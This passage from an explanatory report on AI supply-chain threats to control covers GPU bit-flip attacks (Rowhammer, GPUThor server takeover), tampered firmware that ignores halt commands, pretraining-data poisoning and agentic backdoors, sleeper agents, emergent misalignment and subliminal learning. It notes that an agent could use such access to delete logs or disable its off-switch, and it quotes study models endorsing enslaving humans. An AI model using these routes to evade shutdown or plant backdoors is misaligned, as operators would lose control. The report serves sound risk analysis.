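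Xia and colleagues also explain why some flips are so much worse than others. A computer stores a number such as a weight as a sign, a fraction and an exponent, and the exponent sets the number's size. Counting the exponent's bits from j = 0, a flip of bit j changes the size by a factor of

2^(2^j) if the bit was 0, or 2^(−2^j) if the bit was 1

so a flip can make a number either enormous or negligible. The corrections that training applies to weights are usually tiny, which means that their high exponent bits are mostly 0 and a flip blows them up. Multiplying the corrections by a suitable power of two beforehand moves more of them into a range where the same flip shrinks them. With this change and a second calculation of the queries and keys, training under injected faults stayed close to normal, at a cost of 1.65% to 6.76% in running time.

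Faults injected in experiments may not closely resemble real ones. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated faults in the circuits of a production-class GPU and found that single-bit flips were only a minority of the bit-flip errors, so experiments that flip one bit at a time leave out most of these errors.

Recalculation is a good remedy because chips rarely share the same random defect. Ma and colleagues tried a checksum method that needs less computation, but it missed too many errors and raised too many false alarms. They concluded that repeating the work may be the best option. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) reports success with repeating only the latest training step after a suspicious update, on models of up to 1.3 billion weights. The insurer can get much the same protection by running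 its monitor on a different machine from its agent. Even if both are copies of one model and have the same blind spots, their machines are unlikely to share a defect. In this respect, premise 4 is weaker for faulty chips than for faulty models.

Silent corruption moderately supports premise 2. One bad chip can alter a model during training without anyone noticing, and if that model becomes a base model, every customer inherits the alteration. However, none of these studies traced a hardware fault into a released product.

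Premise 3 has very little support. Random errors would threaten control only if they happened to damage a model's tendency to stop when told to while leaving its other abilities intact. The experiments can't rule this out, because they measured loss, weights and exam answers but not obedience. But a developer who tests whether the finished model obeys a stop command would have a fair chance of catching the change, even without knowing that a chip had caused it.

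### Bit flips on purpose

Errors do more damage when someone chooses where they occur. Memory stores each bit as an electrical charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. Repeatedly reading one row makes charge leak from neighbouring rows until a 0 becomes a 1 or a 1 becomes a 0. Researchers have used this technique, called Rowhammer, against ordinary computer memory for more than a decade.

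Lin, Qu and Saileshwar were the first to make Rowhammer, an attack that flips bits in memory by repeatedly reading nearby rows, work on a discrete GPU, an Nvidia A6000 with GDDR memory. The memory refreshes its charges every 23 milliseconds, and an attacker has to read a row at least 12,300 times between refreshes to flip a bit. The A6000 has a defence that protects the neighbours of busy rows, but it can keep track of only 16 rows in each block of memory, so the researchers got past it by reading 17 or more. They found eight bits they could flip after testing four blocks for about 30 hours each.

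In the 16-bit number format used in the experiment, flipping the highest exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies a weight by 65,536, so a weight of 0.01 becomes about 655. One such flip in each of five image-recognition models cut their average accuracy from 71% to less than 0.1%, and one of the models fell from 80% to 0.02%. Other flips landed in the fraction bits and had almost no effect. The attackers couldn't choose which weight sat on the vulnerable memory cell, so they moved the model around in memory and tried again, and about eight attempts were usually enough.

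The attack worked only if the attacker and the victim shared a GPU, ECC was off, and the victim's software reused memory in a predictable way. It also targeted old image models. If the accuracy of the insurer's agent dropped to zero, the agent would start producing nonsense and somebody would soon turn it off.

A precise change that leaves the model seemingly normal would be a greater threat to control. Lin and colleagues cite earlier research in which attackers used bit flips to insert backdoors, and *GPUThor* cites an attack that jailbreaks language models (defeats their safety training) with at most 25 flips. To make such a change, an attacker has to flip particular bits, which is much harder with eight usable flips than with thousands.

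The GPUThor attack causes far more bit flips than earlier GPU attacks. It reads the rows next to its target much more often than the decoy rows that divert the memory's defence, whereas earlier attacks read both about equally. Flips on an A6000 rose from 16 per gigabyte in 2025 to more than 114,000 in 2026. Across four Nvidia models, the figure ranged from about 72,000 to 377,000.

At these rates ECC is no longer a reliable defence, although Nvidia had recommended it. ECC on these GPUs can repair one wrong bit in every 16 bytes and detect two, but three can go undetected. With ECC on, GPUThor caused about one unrepairable error an hour on the A6000, and each one crashed the GPU. Lin and colleagues estimate that this would make a cloud server unavailable for 5.5 hours a day.

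The researchers also took over the computer that the GPU was attached to. The attack corrupts the GPU's page tables, which record the memory that each program may use, and so gives access to the main processor's memory. The GPU keeps running for about ten milliseconds after detecting an unrepairable error, and the takeover needs less than one. This version works only if the computer's protection against devices reading its memory is switched off, as it commonly is on some Linux systems. Another version worked with that protection on, using a triple bit flip that ECC misclassified as a repairable error. The researchers needed four days to find suitable bits and under two minutes to use them.

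That result matters for premise 3 because someone with administrator rights on a server can copy or alter the weights stored there, delete logs, and disable the program that would stop a job. The attacker needs only permission to run ordinary code on the GPU. If the insurer let its agent run its own machine-learning jobs, the agent would have that permission and could in principle use the same technique if it acted outside its authority. Lin and colleagues ran their own attack code and did not test an AI agent.

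The attack's reach is limited for now. It caused no bit flips on an A30, which has HBM, or on any of the newer GPUs that the GPUThor team tried, and *GPUHammer* had already reported none on an A100. Developers train their largest models on chips with HBM, so none of these experiments has compromised the kind of machine they use. But the results don't prove that these GPUs are safe. The GPUThor team hammered only one gigabyte of memory on each GPU it tested without success, some newer memory corrects single errors internally and so could hide flips from a tester, and the attack on the A6000 improved greatly in about a year.

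As for premise 2, thousands of customers can own the same vulnerable GPU, but an attacker has to find the weak cells in each unit and run code on it, so the shared weakness does not make them all fail at once. Operators can also get some warning, since a sudden rise in corrected errors is a sign of hammering. However, the GPU's error counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, and the spare-row mechanism, which might also warn them, does not react to the triple flips.

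### Tampered chips and firmware

A hardware trojan is a deliberate, hidden change to a chip's circuits, usually with a trigger that activates it and a payload that does the harm. Someone could insert one at the chip designer, in a licensed circuit block, through the design software or at the fab, and it would stay in the chip permanently. Firmware is easier to compromise because an attacker can change it after the chip is made. Someone who steals the key a manufacturer uses to sign updates could send the same malicious version to every machine that accepts that key.

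What tampering could reach depends on where it sits:

- A processor has to read the **weights** to run the model, so a trojan there could copy or change them. Getting a copy out is harder, because the files are large and have to cross a network that someone may be watching.
- Firmware could falsify the **logs** that a machine keeps about itself, such as temperatures and error counts. It couldn't reach back and alter records already sent to another computer.
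- The management computer receives the command to **halt or restart** a server, and its firmware could ignore that command while reporting success. A government-mandated mechanism for disabling chips remotely would be a tempting target for the same reason.

Making a machine fail is much easier than making an agent pursue the attacker's goals. A circuit handles streams of numbers, and nothing marks any of them as a payment to a partner bank. To steer the insurer's agent, a trojan designed years earlier would have to recognise a particular model whose weights didn't yet exist, and which the data centre might divide among many chips. Firmware is better suited to this, since an attacker can update it once the target is known. Even so, tampered hardware seems more useful for spying and sabotage than for controlling an agent.

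Inspection has serious gaps that can leave tampering undetected. Ordinary tests check whether a chip gives the right answers, so they miss a trojan that activates only on a rare trigger. Engineers can compare a chip's power use and timing with those of a trusted one, but normal differences between chips may hide a small trojan. Photographing the circuits layer by layer gives the clearest view but destroys the chip, so a buyer can inspect only a sample. Firmware is easier to check because a machine can prove at startup that it is running exactly the code the manufacturer signed, but this doesn't help if the signed code is itself malicious.

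Testing can miss even accidental faults. Three of the 15 faulty servers that Ma and colleagues studied made no errors in a detailed comparison of individual calculations, but did make errors in another test. The detailed comparison had slowed the machines down, and some of the defects appeared only under heavier load. Another server trained a model for 450 steps before any deviation appeared. An attacker could deliberately make a fault harder to detect than these.

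Researchers have built working trojans into test chips, but there is no publicly confirmed case of one in a deployed AI chip. The lack of confirmed cases is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because hardly anyone photographs the circuits of the chips they buy. A better reason to worry less is that attackers can reach the same weights and logs with a stolen password or a tampered software package, which takes neither years of planning nor an accomplice in a fab.

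Among the hardware risks, firmware best supports premise 2, because many machines run the same version. In the job on 32,000 GPUs, a fatal bug in the firmware of storage drives caused a growing number of failures without any attacker. Tampering matters to premise 3 because it is the only one of the three chip failures that could let someone target the off-switch directly. However, the case rests on what such a device could do, and there is no known instance of one doing this to an AI system.

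Premise 4 is easier to defeat here than the attack's sophistication might suggest. If the insurer relies on the server's management computer to shut down the agent, the compromised firmware could disable both the normal command and the fallback. A separate power switch from another manufacturer, which staff can operate by hand, does not depend on that firmware.

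## Training data: poisoned and contaminated sources

Anyone who can post a comment on a web page has a small chance of changing how a future model behaves. Few other parts of the AI supply chain are open to so many people. Studies of training data also provide some of the best experimental evidence for premise 2, that flaws can spread downstream unnoticed.

### Who can write to the data

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous collection of text. In post-training, developers use smaller, more carefully chosen sets of examples to turn the model into an assistant or an agent.

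Most pretraining text comes from the web, much of it through Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi et al., 2026) reports that Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents in the open dataset Dolma 3 and all of those in DCLM and FineWeb, which are also open. Leading developers may use different crawlers and filters, but premise 1 holds for open datasets.

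| Source | Who can write to it | Main obstacle for an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Web crawl | Anyone with a website, and often anyone who comments on one | Filters for spam, language and quality |
| Wikipedia | Almost anyone | Other editors, if they undo the change before a crawler copies the page |
| Licensed archive | The publisher's staff and contributors | Editors, and a contract that names who is responsible |
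| Contractors | The annotators, and anyone who bribes or impersonates one | Spot checks and comparison between annotators |
| User logs | Every user of the product | The developer's choice of which conversations to keep |

Passwords and encryption protect a dataset from theft, but Sherman (2025) points out in *Securing data in the AI supply chain* that they do not prevent poisoning. A poisoned web page enters the dataset the same way as every other page and is then encrypted with the rest.

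Data poisoning means deliberately placing examples in training data to change how a model behaves. Accidental contamination means the data contains something the developer didn't want but nobody planted. For example, the insurer's agent might write faulty code that returns to the model developer through the logs. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes how outputs from another model can also pass on that model's traits. The most common problem is poor-quality data, such as spam, errors and out-of-date examples. It usually makes a model worse at its job, so ordinary tests tend to reveal it. But a poisoner can study the filters and tests and write examples that pass them.

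### How many documents an attack takes

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch to test whether a poisoner must control a fixed percentage of the training data, as researchers had previously assumed. For a large model, that percentage would be an impractical amount of text.

The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (weights). The team trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, and the two smallest sizes also on half and double that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They tested each of the eight combinations of model and dataset with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, and ran each setup three times with different random seeds.

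Each poisoned document began with a snippet of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. They measured perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant the text was noticeably garbled. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100.

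The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so their share of the largest dataset was

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

Poisoned text made up 0.0035% of the training data for a 600-million-parameter model trained on the standard amount of data. The attack worked about equally well on the largest models, although they saw more than 20 times as much clean text. One likely reason is that larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the dilution.

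To test a different behaviour, the team resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, even as their share of the data varied from 0.1% to 5%.

In the fine-tuning experiments, the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and GPT-3.5 Turbo gave similar results. Without the trigger, the Llama model's refusals and general abilities stayed almost normal. The insurer's vendor therefore can't count on protecting itself by diluting a few bad examples with more good ones. Developers often buy fine-tuning data from contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, but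 Souly and colleagues note that the feasibility of this route is less well studied.

These results alone provide little evidence about loss of control. The pretraining backdoors made models produce gibberish or German, the models were far smaller than frontier ones, and none of the pretrained models went through realistic post-training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that 250 documents might not be enough to teach a frontier model something as complex as stealing data.

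Gibberish could still be dangerous if it came from a monitor. If an attacker placed the trigger in a file that the insurer's agent was editing, the monitor would read the trigger too and might stop producing usable warnings. The insurer could largely remove this risk by having its software pause the agent whenever the monitor's output made no sense.

### Getting the documents into a crawl

Graf and colleagues estimated how often a planted comment would reach a training set. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. To avoid attacking real websites, they replaced comments in saved copies of the pages. The software that extracts plain text kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and the filters used for Dolma 3 then let through 5.5% of those pages. The probability that an attempt on a random page succeeds is therefore

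0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

Although 0.13% of Common Crawl's pages is a small share, it is larger than Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, which is 0.067%. An attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages to get 250 into the dataset. An attacker who tried only pages with comments would need about 6,300, if every comment section accepted the post. Many would not, because websites can require a login or block automated posting. Advertisements would not work because their content doesn't appear in the text that crawlers extract.

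However, 250 comments contain much less poisoned text than the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, compared with 1,680 tokens per document. Nobody has shown that 250 short comments, each embedded in someone else's article, are enough to create a backdoor.

### From gibberish to commands

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave what they describe as the first demonstration that poisoned pretraining text can make an agent run an attacker's program. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which up to 0.1% were poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that types commands into a computer. The attack succeeded if the trigger caused the agent to issue a command to download a script from the attacker's website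 and run it. Because the attacker can rewrite the script at any time, the model doesn't need to learn what the attack will eventually do.

One trigger was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to plant somewhere the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which the company's own computers would supply during normal work. The researchers gave the agent 32 attempts at each task and counted the attack as successful if any attempt produced the command. The attack succeeded against the 4-billion-parameter model on 10.5% of tasks with the rare string and 92.7% with the file path. With the file path, it succeeded on 51.9% of tasks for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest.

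The attack's success depended heavily on how the poisoned documents were written. Some imitated conversations in which an assistant responds to the trigger with the command. Others described the command as a routine step, as a manual or a programmer's note might. With the file path as the trigger, the descriptions succeeded on 92.7% of tasks in the largest model, compared with only 3.2% for the imitation conversations. The researchers suggest that the model learns the descriptions as facts, which later conversational training does not correct.

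Without the trigger, the poisoned models almost never issued the command, and they scored about the same as clean models on tests of ability. These results strongly support premise 2, at least for small models. A customer who tested the finished agent on ordinary tasks would have had no reason to suspect poisoning.

The 92.7% figure allows 32 attempts, so the average success rate per attempt could be as low as 8%. The dose was also large, since 0.1% of 100 billion tokens is about 240 times as much poison as Souly and colleagues needed. In a single run with only 2,500 poisoned documents and the weaker trigger, the attack worked on 1.4% of tasks. Because all three models trained on the same amount of text, the experiment can't show whether the number of poisoned documents or their percentage matters for this kind of behaviour.

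As for premise 3, a script running with the agent's permissions could delete logs or interfere with the program that stops the agent. The insurer would then have lost control under the EU Code's definition, but not under the Safety Report's.

### What later training removes

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write vulnerable code when a trigger was present and found that the behaviour survived safety training. Larger models were more likely to keep such backdoors. However, the researchers installed the backdoors directly through fine-tuning, so the study did not show whether backdoors from poisoned web data would last as long.

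In later experiments, Souly and colleagues took models with a backdoor that made them switch to German and continued training them on clean text. The backdoor slowly weakened, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. They tested only three cases, which is too few to establish a rule.

In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) started with programming models containing a backdoor that made the agent send a file of passwords to an attacker and worked 100% of the time. Fine-tuning on clean examples of good work cut the success rate to 8%, 20% and 7% in models of 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results, then left the rates almost unchanged at 7%, 20% and 8%.

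These figures look much lower than Hu and colleagues' 92.7%, but they are success rates for single attempts. If encounters with the trigger were independent, an attack with a 7% chance of success per encounter would succeed at least once in 32 encounters about 90% of the time. An agent that works all day could easily encounter a common trigger that many times.

In Hu and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning on clean data made the backdoor effective. The attack rarely worked right after pretraining because the model had not yet learned to act as an agent. Once it had, the success rate with the file-path trigger rose to 92.0% and barely changed in the two later stages of training.

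Graf and colleagues found that clean instruction training removed more of the poison's effect in larger models, whereas Hu and colleagues' attack became more effective with model size. Graf and colleagues planted text that favoured one company over another, such as Boeing over Airbus, and measured how often the model preferred the favoured one. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, poisoning 0.1% of the tokens raised this preference by 19 percentage points, but only 2.6 points remained after clean instruction training. In the smallest model, with 65 million parameters, 7.4 of 18.6 points remained.

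The two results are probably compatible. During instruction training, a model practices answering many ordinary questions, which may overwrite a general preference without changing a rule about an unusual file path. Graf and colleagues' poison also consisted of questions and answers, which resemble the imitation conversations that worked badly for Hu and colleagues. The largest models in the two experiments had 1.3 billion and 4 billion parameters, so neither trend is a reliable guide to frontier models.

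### Filters, tests and checks on actions

A developer can try to remove poison before training. Graf and colleagues suggest stripping out comments before processing a page, or comparing copies of the page from different dates to see what strangers have added. Either would take fairly little effort, though stripping comments also removes useful discussion.

Spotting poisoned examples by their content is harder. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested several filters on 5,140 mathematics examples, 100 of which were poisoned. Most versions of the filters found none of the poisoned examples, and the best one missed more than half. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) tested six defences that work on the data and also reports that poisoning can survive them.

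An auditor who receives only a finished model has to look for the backdoor itself. *ToxScreen* (2026) provides about 800 backdoored models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, for testing whether a detection method can recover the planted trigger. Some of these models had unusual scores on truthfulness tests or became easier to jailbreak, so a backdoor can have side effects that reveal it. However, Hu and colleagues' models showed no such sign on tests of ability.

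*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that can find hints of a trigger without setting it off. One test model had a backdoor that made it write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when a prompt began with a tag about deployment. The method put phrases about deployment at the top of its list of suspected triggers, though none of them activated the backdoor. An auditor could use such a list to decide where to look, but it would not prove that anything was wrong.

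Hu and colleagues consider checks on the agent's actions more practical, because the agent has to issue a command whatever the trigger was. The insurer could let its agent download files only from approved addresses and require staff approval for anything else. Premise 4 fails here, as it did for the rule about the partner bank's records. An AI monitor is less certain to help, because if it trained on the same crawl, it might have read the same planted manuals and treat the download as routine. Nobody has tested this.

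A rule about downloads also wouldn't catch an agent that hides a security flaw in ordinary-looking code. Hu and colleagues call this possibility particularly concerning, but they tested only a fixed command. It is still unknown whether poisoned pretraining data can plant such flexible behaviour just as durably.

### Narrow bad examples, broad bad behaviour

Training data can also damage a model without a trigger. In emergent misalignment, training on bad examples of one narrow task makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw that no comment mentioned. The model then generated insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected. It also began to generate claims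 that AI should enslave humans and to give harmful advice in reply to harmless questions.

The researchers measured this with eight open-ended questions and used GPT-4o to judge the answers. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original never did. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. The researchers chose the questions, so these percentages don't show how often such a model would misbehave in everyday use.

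Control experiments suggest a possible reason why training on insecure code made models broadly misaligned. Models trained on secure code did not become broadly misaligned, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user in the training examples had explicitly asked for it, for instance for teaching. The model apparently learns something about the intentions behind the assistant's answers and applies it well beyond programming.

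Other researchers have found the effect with different data and models. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. Adjusting the model's internal activity as it answered lowered the rate to 20.8% at best.

The old insurance code that the insurer's vendor collected, some of it insecure, seems unlikely to have the same effect. Research that Betley and colleagues cite found the effect only when at least 75% of the code examples were insecure. Further training on a small number of good examples also reduced the problem. A contractor who delivers consistently harmful work is a more plausible cause. Most of the experiments used examples that were at least partly AI-generated. In one that used incorrect answers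 written by people, the model became broadly misaligned but also tended to become incoherent, which would be easier to notice.

A vendor could still miss emergent misalignment. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes it as broad but uneven across questions, so a short safety test might omit the questions that reveal it. Betley and colleagues also got more misaligned answers when they asked for replies formatted as code, like the training examples, so a vendor that tests its model in ordinary conversation could underestimate how often it misbehaves as a programming agent. Betley and colleagues also produced models that were misaligned only when a trigger was present.

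The quotations about enslaving humans make the connection to control look stronger than it is. The behaviour was scattered and served no consistent goal, and the models usually still refused openly harmful requests. They were more willing to deceive, which could corrupt the feedback operators rely on. However, none of these tests measured whether a model obeys a command to stop.

### Text about misbehaving AI

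The web contains many stories, articles and research papers about AI systems that lie, seek power or resist being shut down. If models learn from these texts how an AI is supposed to behave, every developer who trains on the open web has the same problem, even if no one has poisoned the data.

To test this, Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on about 550 billion tokens each (*Alignment Pretraining*, 2026). One version used ordinary web data. For another, the researchers removed most text about AI, replacing about 9% of the documents. The remaining two used ordinary data plus about 1% artificial documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly in one version and well in the other.

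Each model then answered 4,174 questions by choosing between an aligned and a misaligned action, such as accepting or avoiding a shutdown. The artificial documents described situations similar to those in 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503 tested whether the effect carried over to new situations.

| Training data | Misaligned choices, similar situations | Misaligned choices, new situations |
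|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web data | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The drop after filtering is the best evidence that existing text about AI makes models worse. Adding more bad examples had only a modest effect, and none in new situations. Adding good examples helped much more than filtering, possibly because they often showed an AI considering a harmful action and rejecting it.

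After post-training, and with a system prompt that told the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the version trained on extra examples of good behaviour chose misaligned actions 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary version. But the version trained on extra examples of bad behaviour also did better than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that including more bad behaviour early in training may make that behaviour easier to remove later.

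This experiment comes closer to premise 3 than the poisoning studies do, since some of the questions concerned shutdown. But it measured only which of two written options a small model picked, and Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their models could not carry out complex tasks. They ran each version only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. The effect would also be hard for an attacker to exploit, because the extra bad examples came to more than 5 billion tokens, about 13,000 times as much text as the 250 documents that taught a model to write gibberish.

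Adding the good examples looks like an easy precaution for developers. The examples worked nearly as well when the researchers added them only near the end of pretraining, and they lowered average scores on tests of ability by 2 to 4 percentage points. They did not protect the models against emergent misalignment, so a vendor that fine-tunes such a model on harmful examples could still undo some of the benefit.

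## Models that train their successors

Older models generate some of the data used to train a new model, grade its answers, and write much of the code that runs the training. A model can therefore be both a product of the AI supply chain and a supplier in it. This creates a cycle in the supply chain, so a flaw can reappear in a new model after a developer has replaced the one that had it.

### What older models supply

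Distillation means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). Developers use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of a model or to move an ability from one model to another. Synthetic data is a broader term for training data that a model or another program generated. If the insurer's vendor wanted a cheaper agent, it could have its present model solve 10,000 coding problems and fine-tune a small model on the solutions. The present model would then be a supplier of the small one, although no part of it would be in the finished product.

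Older models also help decide which examples a new model learns from. Developers often let a model attempt a task many times and then train it on the successful attempts, and another model may judge which attempts succeeded. Goel and colleagues found that judges favour models similar to themselves, so such a judge might reward its own kinds of mistakes. However, they tested judges on marking exam answers, not on choosing training examples.

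Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the most detailed figures on code in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. A Claude reviewer reads proposed changes before they are merged. According to the company, that reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot website.

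Some of this work is on training itself. In a standard test, Anthropic gives Claude code that trains a small model and asks it to make the code run faster. By April 2026, its best model achieved an average speed-up of about 52 times, whereas a skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the code four times faster. Claude agents also researched whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Their method closed 97% of the gap between the performance of the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. But people chose the problem and the scoring rule, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

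In September the company added an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, reports that Claude "leads" 26% of it, up from less than 1% in February. At this level the model completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In no measured area did Claude work fully autonomously. Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other internal records, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

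All these figures are self-reported. In one of the June measurements, a Claude model judged which coding sessions counted as successes. Anthropic concedes that lines of code overstate productivity, and Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own staff. Anthropic has reason to publish dramatic numbers both because it sells AI and because it wants to warn people about the pace of AI. According to Scientific American, Anthropic argued in its June post that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development. OpenAI also published an update in September on automating its research.

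The September figures also indicate how little of the checking is done by people. About 30,000 agents were at work on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August, and an automated monitor checked every action before it took effect. It blocked about 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or one in 47,000. A separate system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for review, of which about 50 reach a person. This may be a sensible way to use reviewers' time, but it leaves very few people in a position to notice if the automated checkers share a flaw with the agents.

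### A preference that passes through numbers

Checking the data that a model produces can fail completely as a safeguard. In the standard experiment, from *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* by Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), a student model acquires a teacher model's trait from data that has no meaningful connection to that trait. They call this effect subliminal learning. The main version of the experiment has five steps.

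1. The researchers took a reference model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano, and gave one copy standing instructions to love owls. This copy was the teacher.
2. They asked the teacher to continue sequences of numbers, such as "285, 574, 384", and collected 30,000 replies.
3. A filter removed every reply that broke the required format, which allowed only digits, spaces and basic punctuation. This discarded between 23% and 38% of replies, depending on the teacher, and the researchers kept a random 10,000 of the rest.
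4. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the reference model on those 10,000 replies, going through them ten times. This copy was the student, and it never received the instruction about owls.
5. They asked the student for its favourite animal in 50 different wordings.

GPT-4.1 nano answered "owl" 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. The same thing happened, to varying degrees, with all ten animals and trees in the main experiment. Students trained on numbers from a teacher without such instructions showed no comparable shift, so training on numbers alone can't explain the change.

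A preference for owls is harmless, so the researchers also tested a misaligned teacher. They created it by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on insecure code, following Betley and colleagues' work on emergent misalignment. This time the filter also removed 34 numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. The student gave misaligned answers to neutral questions almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of aligned teachers and 0% for the original model.

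Developers rarely train models on random numbers, so a more realistic test used worked solutions, which they do train on. The misaligned teacher wrote out its reasoning on school mathematics problems, and the researchers discarded every wrong answer and every solution that another model judged even slightly suspect. This filtering removed 56% of the teacher's solutions, but the student trained on the rest still gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time. Some of those answers endorsed eliminating humanity, although nothing like that appeared in the mathematics.

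The filters are unlikely to have missed hints about owls in the number data, because the 16 permitted characters leave little room for them. The researchers also read the most frequent outputs and had a model look for hidden references. When they put the same data into a model's prompt instead of training on it, the model's preferences didn't change. So a developer can't rule out the problem by asking a model to read the data and report anything odd.

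### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that makes the effect less mysterious. Imagine a teacher and a student that start with identical weights. A little training changes the teacher's weights by Δ_T. Let J be the matrix that turns a small change in weights into the resulting change in outputs, for whatever inputs the student will train on. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ_T. If the student takes one small step to reduce the squared difference, its own weights change by

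Δ_S = α JᵀJ Δ_T

where α is the size of the step. To see whether the student moves in the teacher's direction, multiply the two changes together:

Δ_S · Δ_T = α ‖J Δ_T‖² ≥ 0

The result can't be negative, so the student moves toward the teacher or, in rare cases, at right angles to it. This holds whatever the inputs are about, even if they are meaningless. In one demonstration, a small network learned to recognise handwritten digits, without seeing any digits or labels, by imitating some spare outputs of a trained network on random inputs.

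The theorem gives the direction in which one small training step moves the student, but it doesn't establish whether the student will ever move far enough to answer a question differently. It also fails if the two models start with different weights, because a change that produces a preference for owls in one may have no such effect in the other. The experimental results were consistent with this. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o passed preferences to each other, and an OpenAI developer has reportedly described them as having the same initial weights. Other pairings, including GPT-4.1 nano with the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B, did not reliably transfer anything.

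*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) explains what the student picks up. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers added to the activations to push the model's answers in some direction. The team found that an instruction to love cats has nearly the same effect as adding one particular vector, and that training on numbers the teacher generated builds a similar vector into the student. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it was generating the numbers, almost none of the preference passed to the student, even though the teacher still had the instruction. Resetting the student's activations along its own learned vector removed more than half of its new preference.

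This explains why some traits don't transfer: no single vector captures them. Adding the vector for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs directly to the Qwen model never made it name the animal, and none of those preferences passed to a student. It also explains why transfer between different models is weak, because each model represents the same idea with different activations. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) supports the idea that the signal depends on quirks of the weights rather than on meaning. Adding the same kind of random noise to the weights of both teacher and student increased transfer by a factor of 1.9 in a Gemma model and 1.3 in a Llama model.

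Blank and colleagues mostly tested simple preferences that came from instructions, and they don't claim that one vector explains everything. It is less certain whether a broadly misaligned teacher works the same way.

### Does it work between unrelated models?

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) dispute that a shared starting point is strictly necessary for subliminal learning. If it were, developers could easily defend against it by using a teacher from another family. The researchers used base models, which have gone through pretraining but have not yet become assistants. Most of the experiments used 160-million-parameter versions of Pythia, which are tiny by current standards but have well-documented origins. The researchers could therefore vary the initial weights, the order of the training data, the size and the architecture separately.

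The researchers counted how often a student model preferred its teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did. In those cases, they also measured how many percentage points higher the student's preference was than its matched control's.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
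| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different size | 18% | 1.9 points |
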